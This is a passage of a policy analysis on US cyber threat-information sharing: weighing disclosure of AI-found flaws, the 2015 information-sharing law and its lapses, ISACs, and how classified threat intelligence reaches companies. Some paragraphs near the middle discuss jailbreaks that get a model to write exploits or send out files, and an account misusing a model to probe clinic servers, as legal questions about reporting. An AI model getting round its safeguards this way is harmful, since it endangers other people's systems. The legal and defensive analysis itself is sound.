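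- *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the exact files that contained six flaws linked to Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two of the six, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none.
- Niels Provos, a former Google engineer, did find some of the Mythos bugs again with older and open-weight models, after building software to organise their search, according to Lawfare.

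The results differ partly because the searchers put in different amounts of effort. One model run once misses many flaws, and many models run many times under an expert's direction miss far fewer. Whether a kept flaw stays secret depends on the total search by everyone in the world, so the single-run results make kept flaws look safer than they are. The Windows result is useful as a rough figure for one search campaign. Its 25% could be too high for an agency's best flaws, because all 228 flaws in that result were ones somebody had found, and a few of the models may have learned of the fixes in training. It could also be too low, because more than one group is searching Windows.

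A higher *r* affects the case for keeping a flaw in two ways, depending on who finds it. If a defender finds it first, the maker writes a patch and the agency loses its access, but the public is safer. If an attacker finds it first, people get hurt. Suppose the upload-library flaw is worth $3 million a year to the NSA, and an attack by someone else would cost the clinics $100 million. If the chance of an attacker finding it is 1% a year, the expected loss is $1 million a year, which is less than the benefit of keeping it. At 10%, the expected loss is $10 million a year, and the agency should disclose the flaw. This yearly comparison leaves out discovery by defenders because it ends both the benefit and the risk.

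If AI speeds up attackers' searches tenfold, a flaw therefore has to be ten times as valuable to justify secrecy, even if AI helps defenders more. The example leaves out the danger that attackers could learn of the flaw from the patch, but the clinics will face that danger whenever the patch comes out. A harder problem is that neither 2017 study measured how often attackers in particular find a flaw, so the board has to guess the most important number.

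A shortage of exploitable flaws could instead make agencies less willing to disclose them. *AI Could Shrink the Supply of Exploits Governments Rely On* (Ofonagoro, 2026) describes the cryptographer Matthew Green's argument that governments that rely on hacking tools will have fewer flaws left to exploit if technology companies use AI to find and patch flaws continuously. An agency with three usable flaws will fight harder to keep each one than an agency with three hundred. New code keeps adding flaws, so the supply won't run out, but new flaws in a program that its maker scans every night may last only days.

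On balance, AI most weakens the case for secrecy when a flaw is in popular software that many people scan, such as Linux, browsers and SharePoint. Undisclosed flaws in these programs also endanger the most people. The case has changed less for obscure equipment whose code few outsiders can get, so an agency could reasonably keep a flaw in a foreign army's radio secret under much the same rules as in 2017.

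Before voting to keep a flaw secret, the board could test whether attackers are likely to find it. Staff could run several open-weight models over the software many times, on a classified network, and see whether any of them find the flaw. If a free model does, attackers can too. A failure to find it would be weaker evidence that attackers can't, because an expert with more money might still succeed.

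Annual reviews are also too slow when a better model can appear at any time. Under Executive Order 14409, AI developers can voluntarily give the government access to a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get it. Those partners could soon find any flaw that officials find with the model in that period, and a similarly capable open-weight model may follow months later. The board should review its whole stock of flaws whenever a clearly stronger model comes out, starting with those the new model can find.

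## The law that protects companies when they share

In the United States, companies usually decide whether the government learns of a flaw or an attack. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 removes some of the legal risks companies face when they tell the government or each other about threats. It has lapsed twice since September 2025 and now depends on short extensions. Lawyers often call it "CISA 2015", which is easy to confuse with the agency CISA.

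### Why a company keeps quiet

Suppose criminals are using stolen passwords to get into a regional bank's payment program. The bank's security staff have the attackers' network addresses, a copy of their script and a log of what they did. Other banks could use all of it that afternoon, but the bank's lawyers have several worries:

- Customers named in the log could sue the bank for passing on their data.
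- The bank's regulator could treat the report as an admission of poor security.
- A journalist could obtain the report through a public-records request.
- Comparing notes with rival banks could look like collusion under antitrust law.
- Customers could leave if they hear about the break-in.

The most likely grounds for a lawsuit are the Wiretap Act, the Electronic Communications Privacy Act and similar state laws, according to Mondaq's *CISA 2015 Congress Faces Sept 30 Deadline to Reauthorize Vital Cybersecurity Law*. These laws restrict who may intercept or disclose private communications.

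Even with no legal worries, the bank gains little by sharing information, because the benefit goes to other banks. Lawrence Gordon, Martin Loeb and William Lucyshyn analysed this free-rider problem in 2003. In their model, sharing lets companies reach the same level of security for less money, but each company is tempted to use what the others report and contribute nothing.

Suppose two banks each learn something useful from an attack. Sharing it costs each bank $30,000 in staff time, legal review and legal risk, and saves the other $50,000.

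| | Bank B shares | Bank B keeps quiet |
|---|---|---|
| Bank A shares | A gains $20,000, B gains $20,000 | A loses $30,000, B gains $50,000 |
| Bank A keeps quiet | A gains $50,000, B loses $30,000 | Neither gains anything |

Whatever Bank B does, Bank A is $30,000 better off keeping quiet. The same is true for Bank B, so neither shares, although both would gain if both did. If a law removes $20,000 of the legal cost and risk of sharing, each bank is still $10,000 better off keeping quiet.

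Legal protection helps more when the banks expect to deal with each other again. Suppose sharing costs a bank *c* and benefits the other bank by *b*, and the arrangement has a chance *p* of lasting until the next incident. If both banks always share, each can expect a total of (*b* − *c*)/(1 − *p*). A bank that takes and gives nothing gets *b* once, and then its partner stops sharing. Sharing therefore pays if *p* is at least *c*/*b*. With a benefit of $50,000, *p* must be at least 60% if sharing costs $30,000, but only 20% if it costs $10,000. A law that might expire in December makes sharing less attractive, because the cost could rise again and the arrangement is less likely to last.

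### What companies may share, and with whom

The law covers threat indicators and defensive measures, both defined in the U.S. Code's *Definitions* (2024). A threat indicator is information "necessary to describe or identify" any of several things, including suspicious probing of a network, a way of exploiting a flaw, a trick that gets an employee to let an attacker in, the harm an incident caused, and a security vulnerability itself. Information about a flaw therefore counts even if nobody has attacked it, which is essential for Gold Eagle.

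A defensive measure is anything applied to a system to detect, prevent or reduce a threat or vulnerability, such as a filter rule or a patch. Measures that damage or break into another owner's system without consent don't count, so the law doesn't protect a company that hacks its attackers back.

A company may share threat information with other companies, with state and local governments and with the federal government, "notwithstanding any other provision of law". The U.S. Code lists seven federal recipients: the Director of National Intelligence's office and six departments, namely Homeland Security, Justice, Defense, the Treasury, Energy and Commerce. It also directs agencies to share classified indicators with people who hold clearances. The law doesn't cover sharing with foreign powers, so an American company that sends an indicator straight to Britain's NCSC can't rely on its protection,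 even if other laws allow the report.

Before sharing, a company must remove personal information that it knows is there and that isn't directly related to the threat. The U.S. Code's *Authorizations for preventing, detecting, analyzing, and mitigating cybersecurity threats* lets it do this by hand or with software. The bank would delete customers' names from its log but could keep the address from which the criminals connected, even if that address identified somebody. The test is fairly lenient because it covers only personal information the company knows is there. Still, recent reviews by inspectors general have not found personal information shared in violation of the law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015* (2026).

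### What the protections leave out

The law answers four of the lawyers' five worries, each with gaps.

| Worry | Protection | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuits | Courts must promptly dismiss suits over the sharing | Suits over the break-in itself |
| Regulators | No government may use the information to regulate a company's lawful activities | It can inform new security rules, and regulators can investigate independently |
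| Public records | Federal, state and local bodies must withhold it | Disclosure that a criminal prosecution requires |
| Antitrust | Companies may exchange indicators and help each other respond | No exchange of prices, customer lists or business plans |
| Reputation | None directly | Leaks and gossip |

CISA's own rules help a little with reputation, because the agency needs a company's consent before it names the company to other federal bodies.

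The U.S. Code generally protects a company from lawsuits over what it shares electronically with the federal government only if the company uses the intake process at the Department of Homeland Security. Reports that reach Gold Eagle through CISA, which is part of that department, probably qualify, but a report emailed straight to the Treasury might not. The president can designate another department to run a second intake process after giving Congress 30 days' notice. The Treasury would be eligible, but the Defense Department and the NSA would not. Reporting to CERT/CC may avoid the problem, since it is based at Carnegie Mellon, a private university, and the condition applies only to reports to the federal government.

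The law also restricts what officials may do with the information, which affects whether the NSA could use a flaw that a company submitted for repair. Officials may use indicators only for listed purposes, such as protecting systems, identifying threats and flaws, preventing serious harm and prosecuting certain crimes. Breaking into a foreign server isn't on the list. But under the U.S. Code's *Construction and preemption*, nothing in the law affects authorised intelligence activities, so the NSA could argue that the limit doesn't bind it. The list may be the closest thing to a public rule against offensive use, and it doesn't cover reports that companies make while the law has lapsed.

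The law doesn't require anyone to share. It also doesn't allow federal bodies to withhold indicators from a company that contributes none. This helps a small hospital with nothing to report, but it rules out the most obvious remedy for free riding. A private group isn't bound in the same way and can require its members to contribute.

### A bank, a misused account and a jailbreak

Suppose the bank runs an AI model over its own payment program and finds a flaw that lets a stranger redirect transfers. The law counts both the flaw and the steps for triggering it as threat indicators. If the bank tested the flaw on real accounts, it has to remove the customers' details. It can then report the flaw through CISA, and nobody can successfully sue it for doing so.

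The bank still has some legal exposure, as the lawyer quoted by Pape warned, because the law reduces only the risk that comes from reporting the flaw. A customer who lost money through the flaw can sue. A regulator can't base an enforcement action against the bank's lawful activities on the report, but that protection doesn't cover neglecting a required security check, which isn't lawful, and an examiner who visits the following month may find the same flaw. Banks may also be uneasy about who receives the report, because the Treasury, which leads Gold Eagle, contains the regulator of national banks.

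In another case, an AI developer notices that one account has spent the night using its model to probe the upload servers of 300 clinics. The developer wants to warn CISA, the clinics and rival developers, because the person will probably open an account elsewhere. The probing, the scripts and the servers used count as indicators. If the account holder is the attacker, the name is arguably related to the threat and can stay in the warning. If someone stole the account, the account holder is another victim and the developer should remove the name.

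The developer's case may depend on the 2015 law more than the bank's does, because the developer's evidence is a customer's conversations. Communications privacy laws might otherwise forbid sharing them, and the 2015 law overrides those laws. It doesn't override contracts or terms of service, so the developer would want terms that permit such reports.

Protection is doubtful if the account holder has only broken the developer's rules. The law's definition of a threat excludes an action that "solely involves a violation of a consumer term of service". Reselling access to a model without attacking anyone may fall within this exclusion. If so, developers who shared the reseller's payment details with each other would have no protection under this law from privacy suits or antitrust claims. If a buyer uses the account to attack a clinic, the exclusion does not apply to that attack.

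The hardest case is a jailbreak, a way of wording requests so that a model ignores its safeguards. Suppose a developer finds one that makes its model write working exploits, and suspects that rivals' models have the same weakness. The law counts a method of "defeating a security control" as an indicator, but it defines security controls as protections for the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system or its information. The model's safeguard protects other people's systems by stopping the model from helping to attack them. A court could accept that as a security control, but a developer that shared the jailbreak would risk doing so without the law's protection.

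Whether the law applies to a jailbreak depends heavily on what the jailbreak does. One that tricks an AI assistant into sending out a company's files defeats a protection for those files, so it easily fits the definition. If a jailbreak gets a model to explain how to make a poison, no computer system is at risk, and the law almost certainly doesn't apply.

Michael Daniel, a former Obama adviser, leads the Cyber Threat Alliance, a group of companies that share threat information. He thinks the law's current definitions could cover much of what AI requires, but he would update them to include distillation attacks, in which someone trains a model on another model's outputs without permission (Roll Call, *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate*, 2026).

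GAO reported similar doubts on 20 November 2026, according to Bureaucracy Times' *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice* (2026). Experts told GAO that uncertainty about liability was a key reason companies hesitate to share information about AI tools. GAO added that AI-specific threats are difficult to report because the law predates generative AI. Its 16 policy options included long-term liability protection for sharing.

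### How the information travels

Most companies don't send every indicator to the government. Many belong to an ISAC (Information Sharing and Analysis Center), a membership body through which companies in one industry share threat information. Banks have had one since 1999, and the White House proposed one for AI in 2025. When the regional bank reports the attack on its payment program, the ISAC's analysts can check the report, remove the bank's name and send it to the other members. Removing the name eases much of the worry that reporting an attack will hurt a company's reputation. An ISAC also makes free riding harder, because its members deal with each other for years and can notice who never contributes.

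Federal agencies use ISACs too. Nine of the 14 agencies GAO reviewed shared information through them, according to MSSP Alert's *GAO warns information sharing needed to defend critical infrastructure from cyber attackers*. GAO counted 11 sharing methods in all. CISA and the FBI ran central services for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors, while the other 12 agencies dealt with their own sectors. In 2023 GAO criticised the government for having no plan to assess whether to retire some of these methods. A water company could easily receive the same warning from several agencies, or miss it because each agency assumed another had sent it.

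Senders commonly mark reports with the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how far the recipient may pass them on:

- Red is for the individual recipients only.
- Amber is for the recipient's organisation and those of its clients who need to know. "Amber+Strict" leaves out the clients.
- Green is for the wider professional community, but not for publication.
- Clear means that anyone may see it.

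The bank might label its report amber while it is still removing the intruders, so that they don't learn what it knows. A week later, it might change the label to green. The labels are a convention, but the 2015 law gives them some legal force because it requires recipients to obey lawful restrictions set by the sender. A company that posted an amber report online could therefore lose its protection under the law.

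CISA has run a free machine-to-machine feed called Automated Indicator Sharing since 2016. A participant signs an agreement, sets up a server that connects to CISA's, and links that server to its own security equipment, which then receives indicators automatically. The feed uses two standards. STIX (Structured Threat Information Expression) describes each indicator in fields that software can read, such as a file fingerprint, the malicious program it belongs to, and the date after which to ignore the indicator. TAXII (Trusted Automated Exchange of Intelligence Information) governs how the servers request and deliver those records. A hospital's firewall can block a listed address within seconds, which helps against attackers whose AI agents also work in seconds.

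According to the Congressional Research Service, most of the feed's indicators come from government agencies. Some come from secret operations, but the indicators themselves must be unclassified.

### What the audits found

The DHS Office of Inspector General's *CISA Has Not Finalized Plans for Automated Cyber Threat Information Sharing* (2025) gives yearly figures for the feed, counting defensive measures together with threat indicators.

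| Year | Items shared | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 1.7 million | 188 |
| 2018 | 4.4 million | 252 |
| 2019 | 4.6 million | 268 |
| 2020 | 12.0 million | 304 |
| 2021 | 9.9 million | 150 |
| 2022 | 0.8 million | 135 |
| 2023 | 1.1 million | 88 |
| 2024 | 10.3 million | 105 |

The volume fell by 93% between 2020 and 2022, mainly because one federal agency stopped contributing over security concerns, according to SC Media's *Federal threat sharing system revival promised by CISA*. It recovered in 2024 mainly because one cybersecurity platform joined that March. The platform added more than four million items to each of two collections, one for federal agencies and one for the public. Without it, the 2024 total would have been under 2.3 million. The totals also seem to count an item once for each collection it appears in, so the number of distinct indicators may be much lower.

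The number of participants has fallen by 65% since 2020. The Record's *CISA pledges to resolve threat sharing program issues* quotes an earlier audit that attributed the decline partly to CISA's lack of a strategy for recruiting and keeping contributors. The feed costs about $1 million a month to run, or roughly $114,000 a year for each of the 105 participants. That could be good value if the participants pass indicators on to thousands of others, as an ISAC can, but the audit doesn't measure this.

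It is harder to tell whether the feed stops attacks. The DHS Office of Inspector General (2022) found limited progress on the quality of the information in 2019 and 2020. In 2025 its auditors asked 135 participants for their views, and only ten replied, none of them federal. Those ten found the feed useful, but participants who like it may be more likely to reply.

GAO's *Cybersecurity* (2025) concluded that the law had "positively contributed" to sharing, since companies had no readily available way to share before it. That is probably right, but more sharing does not necessarily mean better protection. Ten million outdated attacker addresses would protect a hospital less than one good description of how the attackers get in, and attackers can now change their addresses more easily than their methods.

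The government's side of the exchange has also shrunk. In March 2025 the Department of Homeland Security ended the Critical Infrastructure Partnership Advisory Council, which had let officials and companies discuss threats without the usual open-meeting rules. CISA lost about a third of its staff that year and stopped funding the ISAC for state and local governments. Daniel told Roll Call that CISA was sending fewer alerts, which he attributed to lower "staffing and dollars". In the two-bank example, fewer alerts reduce *b*, the benefit of taking part, and a liability law can't make up for that loss.

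### Two lapses and a series of extensions

Congress gave the law an expiry date because many people in 2015 had serious concerns about the powers it granted, according to Lawfare. Privacy was the main concern. Little evidence of the feared abuse emerged in the law's first ten years, but the expiry date has since become a bargaining tool.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 30 September 2025 | The law expired as a government shutdown began |
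| 12 November 2025 | Congress revived it until 30 January 2026 |
| 31 January 2026 | It lapsed again |
| 3 February 2026 | Congress revived it until 30 September |
| September 2026 | A stopgap funding bill moved the date to 11 December |
| 8 December 2026 | The House introduced another stopgap that would extend it |

*Major cyber info-sharing law would get a brief reprieve* (Matishak, 2026) reported that the bill of 8 December would fund the government until 19 March. The bill came three days before the law was due to expire.

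Information that companies shared before a lapse keeps its protection. It is less clear whether information shared during a lapse is protected. *Congress Reauthorizes CISA 2015 Through September*, a legal analysis, describes the February 2026 renewal as retroactive to September 2025, while Bureaucracy Times, citing CISA's guidance, lists both lapses as periods without protection. Even if the renewal is retroactive, a company deciding in October 2025 whether to send a report couldn't have known what Congress would do in February.

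The main obstacle to a long renewal has been Rand Paul, the Republican chairman of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who wants the renewal to bar federal officials from pressing social media companies to restrict speech. Paul objects to CISA's past work on disinformation. The Biden administration denied that this work had infringed free speech, and Gary Peters, the committee's senior Democrat, has accused Paul of confusing the 2015 law with the agency. Congress could judge the proposed ban on its merits in a separate bill, since the 2015 law concerns attacks on computer systems and already excludes anything the First Amendment protects.

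Industry and the Trump administration both want a long renewal without that condition. On 1 November, 35 business groups asked Congress for a ten-year renewal, arguing that AI had made fast sharing more urgent (Starks, 2026, *Business groups mount fresh campaign for long-term renewal of information sharing law*). The House's version of the annual defence bill includes a ten-year extension, but the Senate's doesn't. The deadlock may ease in 2027, when Democrats take control of the Senate and Maggie Hassan, who has co-sponsored a ten-year extension, is expected to replace Paul as chair.

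Daniel would prefer a medium-term renewal of the current text, to give lawmakers time to update it for AI. The difference between this and the ten-year renewal the industry wants is smaller than it seems, because Congress can amend a ten-year law at any time. An earlier expiry date would force lawmakers to revisit the law, but since 2025 such dates have mostly led to more extensions.

A White House official told reporters in July that the 2015 law had made Gold Eagle possible and that without renewal the effort would be "fundamentally challenged", The Record reported. That is partly true, but CERT/CC coordinated the repair of flaws for decades before the law existed, and the software for taking in reports would keep running. *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* suggests contract terms between the government and participants as a fallback. A contract could promise confidentiality, but it couldn't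 stop an outsider from suing or exempt competitors from antitrust law when they compare plans for scanning software. If the law lapsed, Gold Eagle would probably lose more of its coordination between companies than of its flaw reports.

### Whether sharing fell during the lapses

Lawyers expected companies to share less if the law lapsed. During the first lapse, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Expires* (2025) told companies to examine immediately whether they could keep sharing. Mayer Brown (2025) warned that sharing "may be chilled". The Congressional Research Service thought the market for cybersecurity services might collapse without the law's explicit permissions.

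Daniel, whose organisation handles such exchanges every day, had not seen "too much change" by October 2026. He thought the uncertainty had possibly discouraged new organisations from starting to share and existing ones from sharing more. Daniel is well placed to judge, but he is only one observer, and his members are security companies whose business depends on sharing, so a hospital's lawyers, for example, may have reacted quite differently.

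No public figures show whether the lapses reduced sharing. The inspector general's data end in 2024, before either lapse. Monthly totals for the feed wouldn't be enough, because a single contributor joining or leaving has changed the volume about tenfold even while the law was in force. The first lapse also coincided almost exactly with the shutdown, when many federal staff were on leave, so either could have caused a drop that October. The second lapse lasted only three days.

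CISA could learn more by tracking how much the same companies shared before, during and after the first lapse. It could also compare American companies with foreign contributors to the feed. The shutdown affected the service for both groups, but many foreign contributors had less reason to worry about American lawsuits. If American companies shared less and foreign ones didn't, the loss of legal protection would be the most likely explanation.

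Even a finding of no effect would be weak evidence about a permanent expiry, because companies in October 2025 had good reason to expect a renewal, and many had agreements and habits that could carry them through six weeks. If Daniel is right about newcomers, the damage would be fewer organisations signing up each year. CISA and the ISACs each have the sign-up numbers for their own feeds.

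## How classified threat information reaches companies

The 2015 law mostly covers what companies tell the government and each other. Agencies also know things about attackers that companies don't, and they classify some of it. The law requires them to set up procedures for sharing classified threat indicators with cleared people outside government, and for declassifying indicators that the public may see. It doesn't entitle any company to a clearance or a warning.

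### What the secrecy protects

Agencies usually classify a report to protect its source, not the facts in it. Publishing the addresses of attacking servers might do no harm if they were in a victim's log, but if they appear only in the hackers' private messages, publishing them reveals that somebody reads those messages.

Britain lost an intelligence source in 1927 by disclosing what it had intercepted. To justify breaking off relations with the Soviet Union, ministers read out Soviet telegrams in Parliament. Moscow switched to a cipher system that British codebreakers couldn't break, and they lost access to its diplomatic messages for years.

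The United States has three levels of classification, defined by the harm that a leak could reasonably be expected to cause. A leak of Confidential information could damage national security, a leak of Secret information could damage it seriously, and a leak of Top Secret information could do "exceptionally grave" damage. To see a document, a person must have clearance at the right level and need the document for their work, a requirement called "need to know". Some intelligence, including much of what the NSA intercepts, is also "sensitive compartmented information", which is open only to people an agency has admitted to that compartment.

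A report may also carry the marking "originator controlled", or ORCON. CISA could then read an NSA report about water utilities but would have to ask the NSA before passing it on. Under *ICD 710*, a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), the agency that produces a report chooses its markings. The agency must decide separately how secret the information is and who may receive it, and use the lowest classification level and the loosest sharing controls that are appropriate.

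A company that wants to read classified threat reports needs an employee with a personnel clearance. She can't apply for one on her own because a government agency has to sponsor her, and investigators look into things like her debts, foreign contacts and any criminal record. The company needs a facility clearance to keep classified papers on its premises. For compartmented information, it also needs access to a room built to prevent eavesdropping, where visitors leave their phones outside. A water utility with thirty employees is unlikely to have any of these.

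### One report, four ways out

Suppose the NSA secretly reads a chat channel used by six members of a foreign hacking group. On Monday morning it learns that the group will use an AI framework to break into thirty American water utilities, starting on Thursday. The messages identify the utilities, the twelve servers the attacks will come from, and the unusual order in which the framework tries login pages. They also show that the group aims to stop the pumps.

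| Route | Who can use the information | What is lost | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declassify the facts | Everybody, including the hackers | Probably the NSA's access to the channel | No fixed limit; a few days if senior officials push |
| Write a tearline | All thirty utilities | The servers, the login pattern and perhaps the names | 24 hours if urgent, otherwise 7 days |
| Brief cleared staff | The few utilities with somebody cleared | The freedom to tell colleagues | Hours for cleared staff, months for others |
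| Feed a protective service | The service's customers, without knowing it | The explanation, and any protection for non-customers | The next update, perhaps two or three days |

Declassifying the report would give the utilities the most detail. But only six people could have known all of it, so the group would soon work out that somebody was reading the channel. The group could also rent new servers before Thursday, which would make the published addresses useless.

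A tearline is a version of a classified report written for wider release. The name comes from printing the releasable text below a line where the reader could tear the page. ODNI's *Tearline Production and Dissemination*, a 2012 directive, requires the tearline to agree with the original report but lets the agency leave out anything that would identify the source. For example, the NSA might write that a capable group plans to attack water utilities this week and that operators should disconnect remote access to their pumps. A utility could protect itself with that information but couldn't check whether the hackers are already in its systems.

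The directive requires most originator-controlled reports about threats to include a tearline from the start. If an agency receives threat information that names specific American targets and hasn't yet evaluated it, the tearline must be unclassified and indicate how credible the source is. An agency that refuses a request must explain why, and the requester can appeal, ultimately to the Director of National Intelligence.

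The exceptions are broad, though. Agencies may leave out compartmented information and anything a foreign government supplied under restrictions, which could cover most of the water report. The 24-hour limit also starts only when somebody requests a tearline. The utilities can't request one because they don't know the report exists, so an official who has read it must realize they need it and make the request.

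The third route is a briefing. Suppose five of the thirty utilities have a director with a clearance and a secure room within driving distance. By Monday evening those five directors could hear everything, including the server addresses. None of them could enter the addresses into the utility's firewall, because the firewall isn't a classified system. A director might get permission to tell her engineer to disconnect the pumps, but not why. He would then have to drive to the pumping station every few hours to run them by hand, and without knowing the reason, he might reasonably ask whether the disconnection could wait until next week.

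In the fourth route, the NSA gives the addresses and the login pattern to an internet provider with cleared staff, who load them into filters inside a secure facility. The provider then blocks the hackers' connections to its customers. Nobody at the utility learns of the threat, so the pumps stay online, and a thirteenth server would get through unless the filter recognised the login pattern. Hackers who can reach some targets but not others may also suspect that a secret list exists, although an ordinary commercial block list could have the same effect.

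The agencies can use more than one route. In this case, the provider could get the addresses on Monday and the utilities could get a tearline on Tuesday, while the five directors get the full briefing. The NSA could declassify information about the servers a month later, once the group has abandoned them. *Before the Next Mythos Moment* (Hersman, 2026) recommends tearlines and this kind of time-driven downgrading for sharing intelligence with AI companies.

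### Enhanced Cybersecurity Services

The best-documented American protective service is Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS). It grew out of a 2012 pilot for defence contractors, and in February 2013 President Obama ordered the Department of Homeland Security to extend it to all 16 critical infrastructure sectors. Other agencies supplied threat indicators to the department, whose analysts checked them for relevance and for personal data, then sent them over a classified connection to accredited providers.

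By 2021 the providers offered three services, according to CISA's *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Fact Sheet* (2021). One blocked connections to listed website names, another filtered emails, and the third checked network traffic records and alerted the customer to anything suspicious. Any US-based organisation could sign up. CISA called ECS the only commercial service that used sensitive and classified threat information to protect networks.

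The main public evaluation is an early report by the DHS Office of Inspector General, *Implementation Status of the Enhanced Cybersecurity Services Program* (2014). In March 2014, participants came from only three of the 16 sectors, and by May 40 organisations were taking part. Two providers were operating, and the department had added none since taking over the programme. Another 22 companies had signed agreements to join as providers or to protect their own networks, but most didn't yet meet the security requirements, and vetting a company could take eight months.

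The indicators were also disappointing. The department sent out 50 to 60 of them three times a week, and its analysts reviewed each one by hand. One of the two providers told the auditors that some were redundant, that the format varied, and that most of the information was unclassified and available elsewhere. The department could not have refuted these complaints because it had no way to check whether the indicators were accurate or unique to ECS.

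These findings are twelve years old, and some of the faults may no longer exist. But seven years after the audit, ECS still had only three providers. CISA has archived its page *Enhanced Cybersecurity Services (ECS)*, which may be out of date, and it is unclear whether the service still takes customers.

The provider could test such a service fairly by running the secret list alongside good commercial ones and counting the real attacks that only the secret list caught. If there were hardly any, the secure rooms and the eight months of vetting would be difficult to justify.

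### Programmes that work in both directions

Electric utilities in the Cybersecurity Risk Information Sharing Program (CRISP) put sensors on their networks and send the data to analysts, who examine it with both classified and unclassified tools. The analysts send alerts to the whole sector and, where necessary, brief individual utilities about their own sites. The Department of Energy developed CRISP with the utilities and handed its management to the E-ISAC, the industry's information sharing and analysis center, in 2014.

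This design gets around part of the secrecy problem. If a utility's own traffic includes a connection to a hacker's server, the analysts can tell the engineer which machine and connection to look at. The server's address is already in the utility's log, so the analysts reveal only that it matters. An older count by the department put participation at more than 26 of the country's roughly 3,000 utilities. Participants tend to be large, and the small utilities that most need outside analysts are the least likely to take part. The department has said that participating utilities serve more than three quarters of customers in the continental United States.

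Utilities also have reason to be careful with the E-ISAC because it belongs to the body that enforces security standards for the grid. Ball (2025) testified to Congress that the centre's information sharing is voluntary and separate from enforcement. According to the *E-ISAC Information Sharing Guide* (2026) from APPA, the association of public power utilities, the centre removes details that identify a member before distributing a report more widely, unless the member agrees to include them.

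The NSA works with defence contractors and technology companies through its Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which opened in December 2020. According to AFCEA, a defence technology association, the centre offers contractors free services, including one that blocks dangerous web domains and one that looks for weaknesses visible from the internet. MeriTalk reported that Morgan Adamski, the centre's chief at the time, said it had more than 1,000 partners. Security companies such as CrowdStrike share what they see on customers' networks, and the NSA compares it with classified intelligence.

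A thousand partners is a lot for an organisation that used to avoid publicity, but the NSA puts the defence industry at more than 100,000 companies. Even if every partner were a defence contractor, the centre would be talking to about 1% of the industry. Talking to security companies may matter more than that figure suggests, since each can protect thousands of customers. The number of partners doesn't show how many attacks the centre has stopped.

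Britain also brings company staff into the NCSC. Under Industry 100, a scheme started in 2017 and named after its original target of 100 people, employees of private companies work there part-time while their employers keep paying them. They need security clearance and can't take secrets back to their companies, but they can help analysts write unclassified warnings that engineers can use. For example, a secondee from a water company can tell an analyst that a draft warning names the wrong kind of controller, or that nobody can install the recommended fix before March.

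The United States has relied more on granting clearances to people in their existing jobs. The order that expanded ECS also told the Department of Homeland Security to speed up clearances for the staff of critical infrastructure operators. Hersman, who used to run the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency, expects clearing private-sector staff to remain slow and the cleared group to stay small and limited to US citizens. She suggests adding "one-time read-ons", which give a person access to a single secret without permanently adding them to the group. Under the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), partnerships with AI companies may include help with vetting their staff, but this doesn't guarantee anyone a clearance.

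### Complaints and audits

Companies often complain that warnings arrive late or are too general to act on, that cleared executives can't tell their own engineers what they heard, and that the government collects more information than it shares. Some officials partly agree. MeriTalk's *NSA cyber official discusses cyber partnerships* reports that Adamski acknowledged the government sometimes sends its partners information without any context.

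The government also worries that it doesn't know enough about mounting threats. For that reason, the White House told regulators on 7 December 2026 to review their policies and find ways to encourage companies to share more, Geller (2026) reported in *White House pushes regulators to boost voluntary cybersecurity information sharing*. A company that hears nothing useful back has little reason to help, so better warnings might improve the government's knowledge as much as another request would.

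The official audits are more favourable. Every two years, the inspectors general of seven agencies jointly review how those agencies apply the 2015 law. The Intelligence Community Office of the Inspector General's *Interagency Joint Report on Compliance with the Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act* (2025), which covers 2023 and 2024, concludes that the agencies classified indicators properly and authorised clearances for companies' staff "as needed". It also finds that their sharing was timely and adequate, except that the Commerce Department shared only when required.

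But the same review found barriers to sharing, as did earlier ones. In 2019 the inspectors named classification levels as a barrier, according to C4ISRNET's *How good is the government at threat information sharing* (2019). In 2023 they found that long-standing policy and technical problems hindered rapid sharing, according to CyberScoop's *Age-old problems to sharing cyber threat info remain, IG report finds*. Neither the 2023 review nor the 2025 one made recommendations.

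The good marks and the complaints can both be accurate, because each inspector general assessed whether an agency had followed the law and its own procedures. An NSA officer who sends a utility a vague tearline on the seventh day has followed the rules, even if the utility has already been attacked. Likewise, "properly classified" means that the officer applied the rules correctly, not that the rules keep the right amount secret.

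There is good reason to think that intelligence agencies keep too much secret. In January 2022 Avril Haines, then the Director of National Intelligence, told two senators that flaws in the classification system were harming national security by slowing information sharing. The incentives also favour secrecy. Officers have to answer for releasing information if it leads to the loss of a source, but they rarely hear about it when a week's delay leaves a utility exposed to an attack that the information could have prevented.

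One unit at the Treasury seems to have a better arrangement. Its staff follow intelligence about threats to financial companies, have the department's intelligence office verify it, rewrite it at an unclassified level, and send it to the industry. They work with banks all the time, so they are more likely than an intercept analyst to know which details a bank needs.

### Why agencies hesitate, and what happened in 2022

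Agencies are cautious mainly because they could lose a source, and this can be a good reason. If the NSA keeps reading the hackers' channel for two more years, it may be able to warn of ten more attacks. Losing the channel to give better details about the first attack would then leave the utilities worse off too. The information may also come from an ally that would stop sharing if it became public. A raw intercept may also be wrong, and if thirty utilities disconnect their pumps because of a hacker's idle boast, they will take the next warning less seriously.

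The United States and Britain accepted such risks before Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine. From December 2021 they released intelligence findings about Russian troop plans and pretexts Moscow might invent for an attack. On 15 February 2022 a flood of junk traffic disrupted the websites of Ukrainian banks and the defence ministry. Three days later the White House official Anne Neuberger publicly blamed Russia's military intelligence service, saying infrastructure known to belong to it had been sending large amounts of traffic to Ukrainian addresses. She called the speed of that attribution very unusual.

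The warnings didn't prevent the invasion, which began on 24 February, and several European governments had doubted them. But the main prediction was right, and the releases made it harder for Russia to pass off an invented pretext as real. In March, federal agencies gave detailed classified briefings to cleared staff at the companies they thought most at risk from Russian hackers, while President Biden publicly urged all companies to strengthen their defences.

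The releases before the invasion are strong evidence that agencies can release secrets within days if the president wants them to, but much weaker evidence about everyday cyber defence. They involved a few important findings that had the attention of the most senior officials, which a list of twelve server addresses will not get. Commercial satellite pictures had also already shown the troops.

### Whether release can keep up with AI-run attacks

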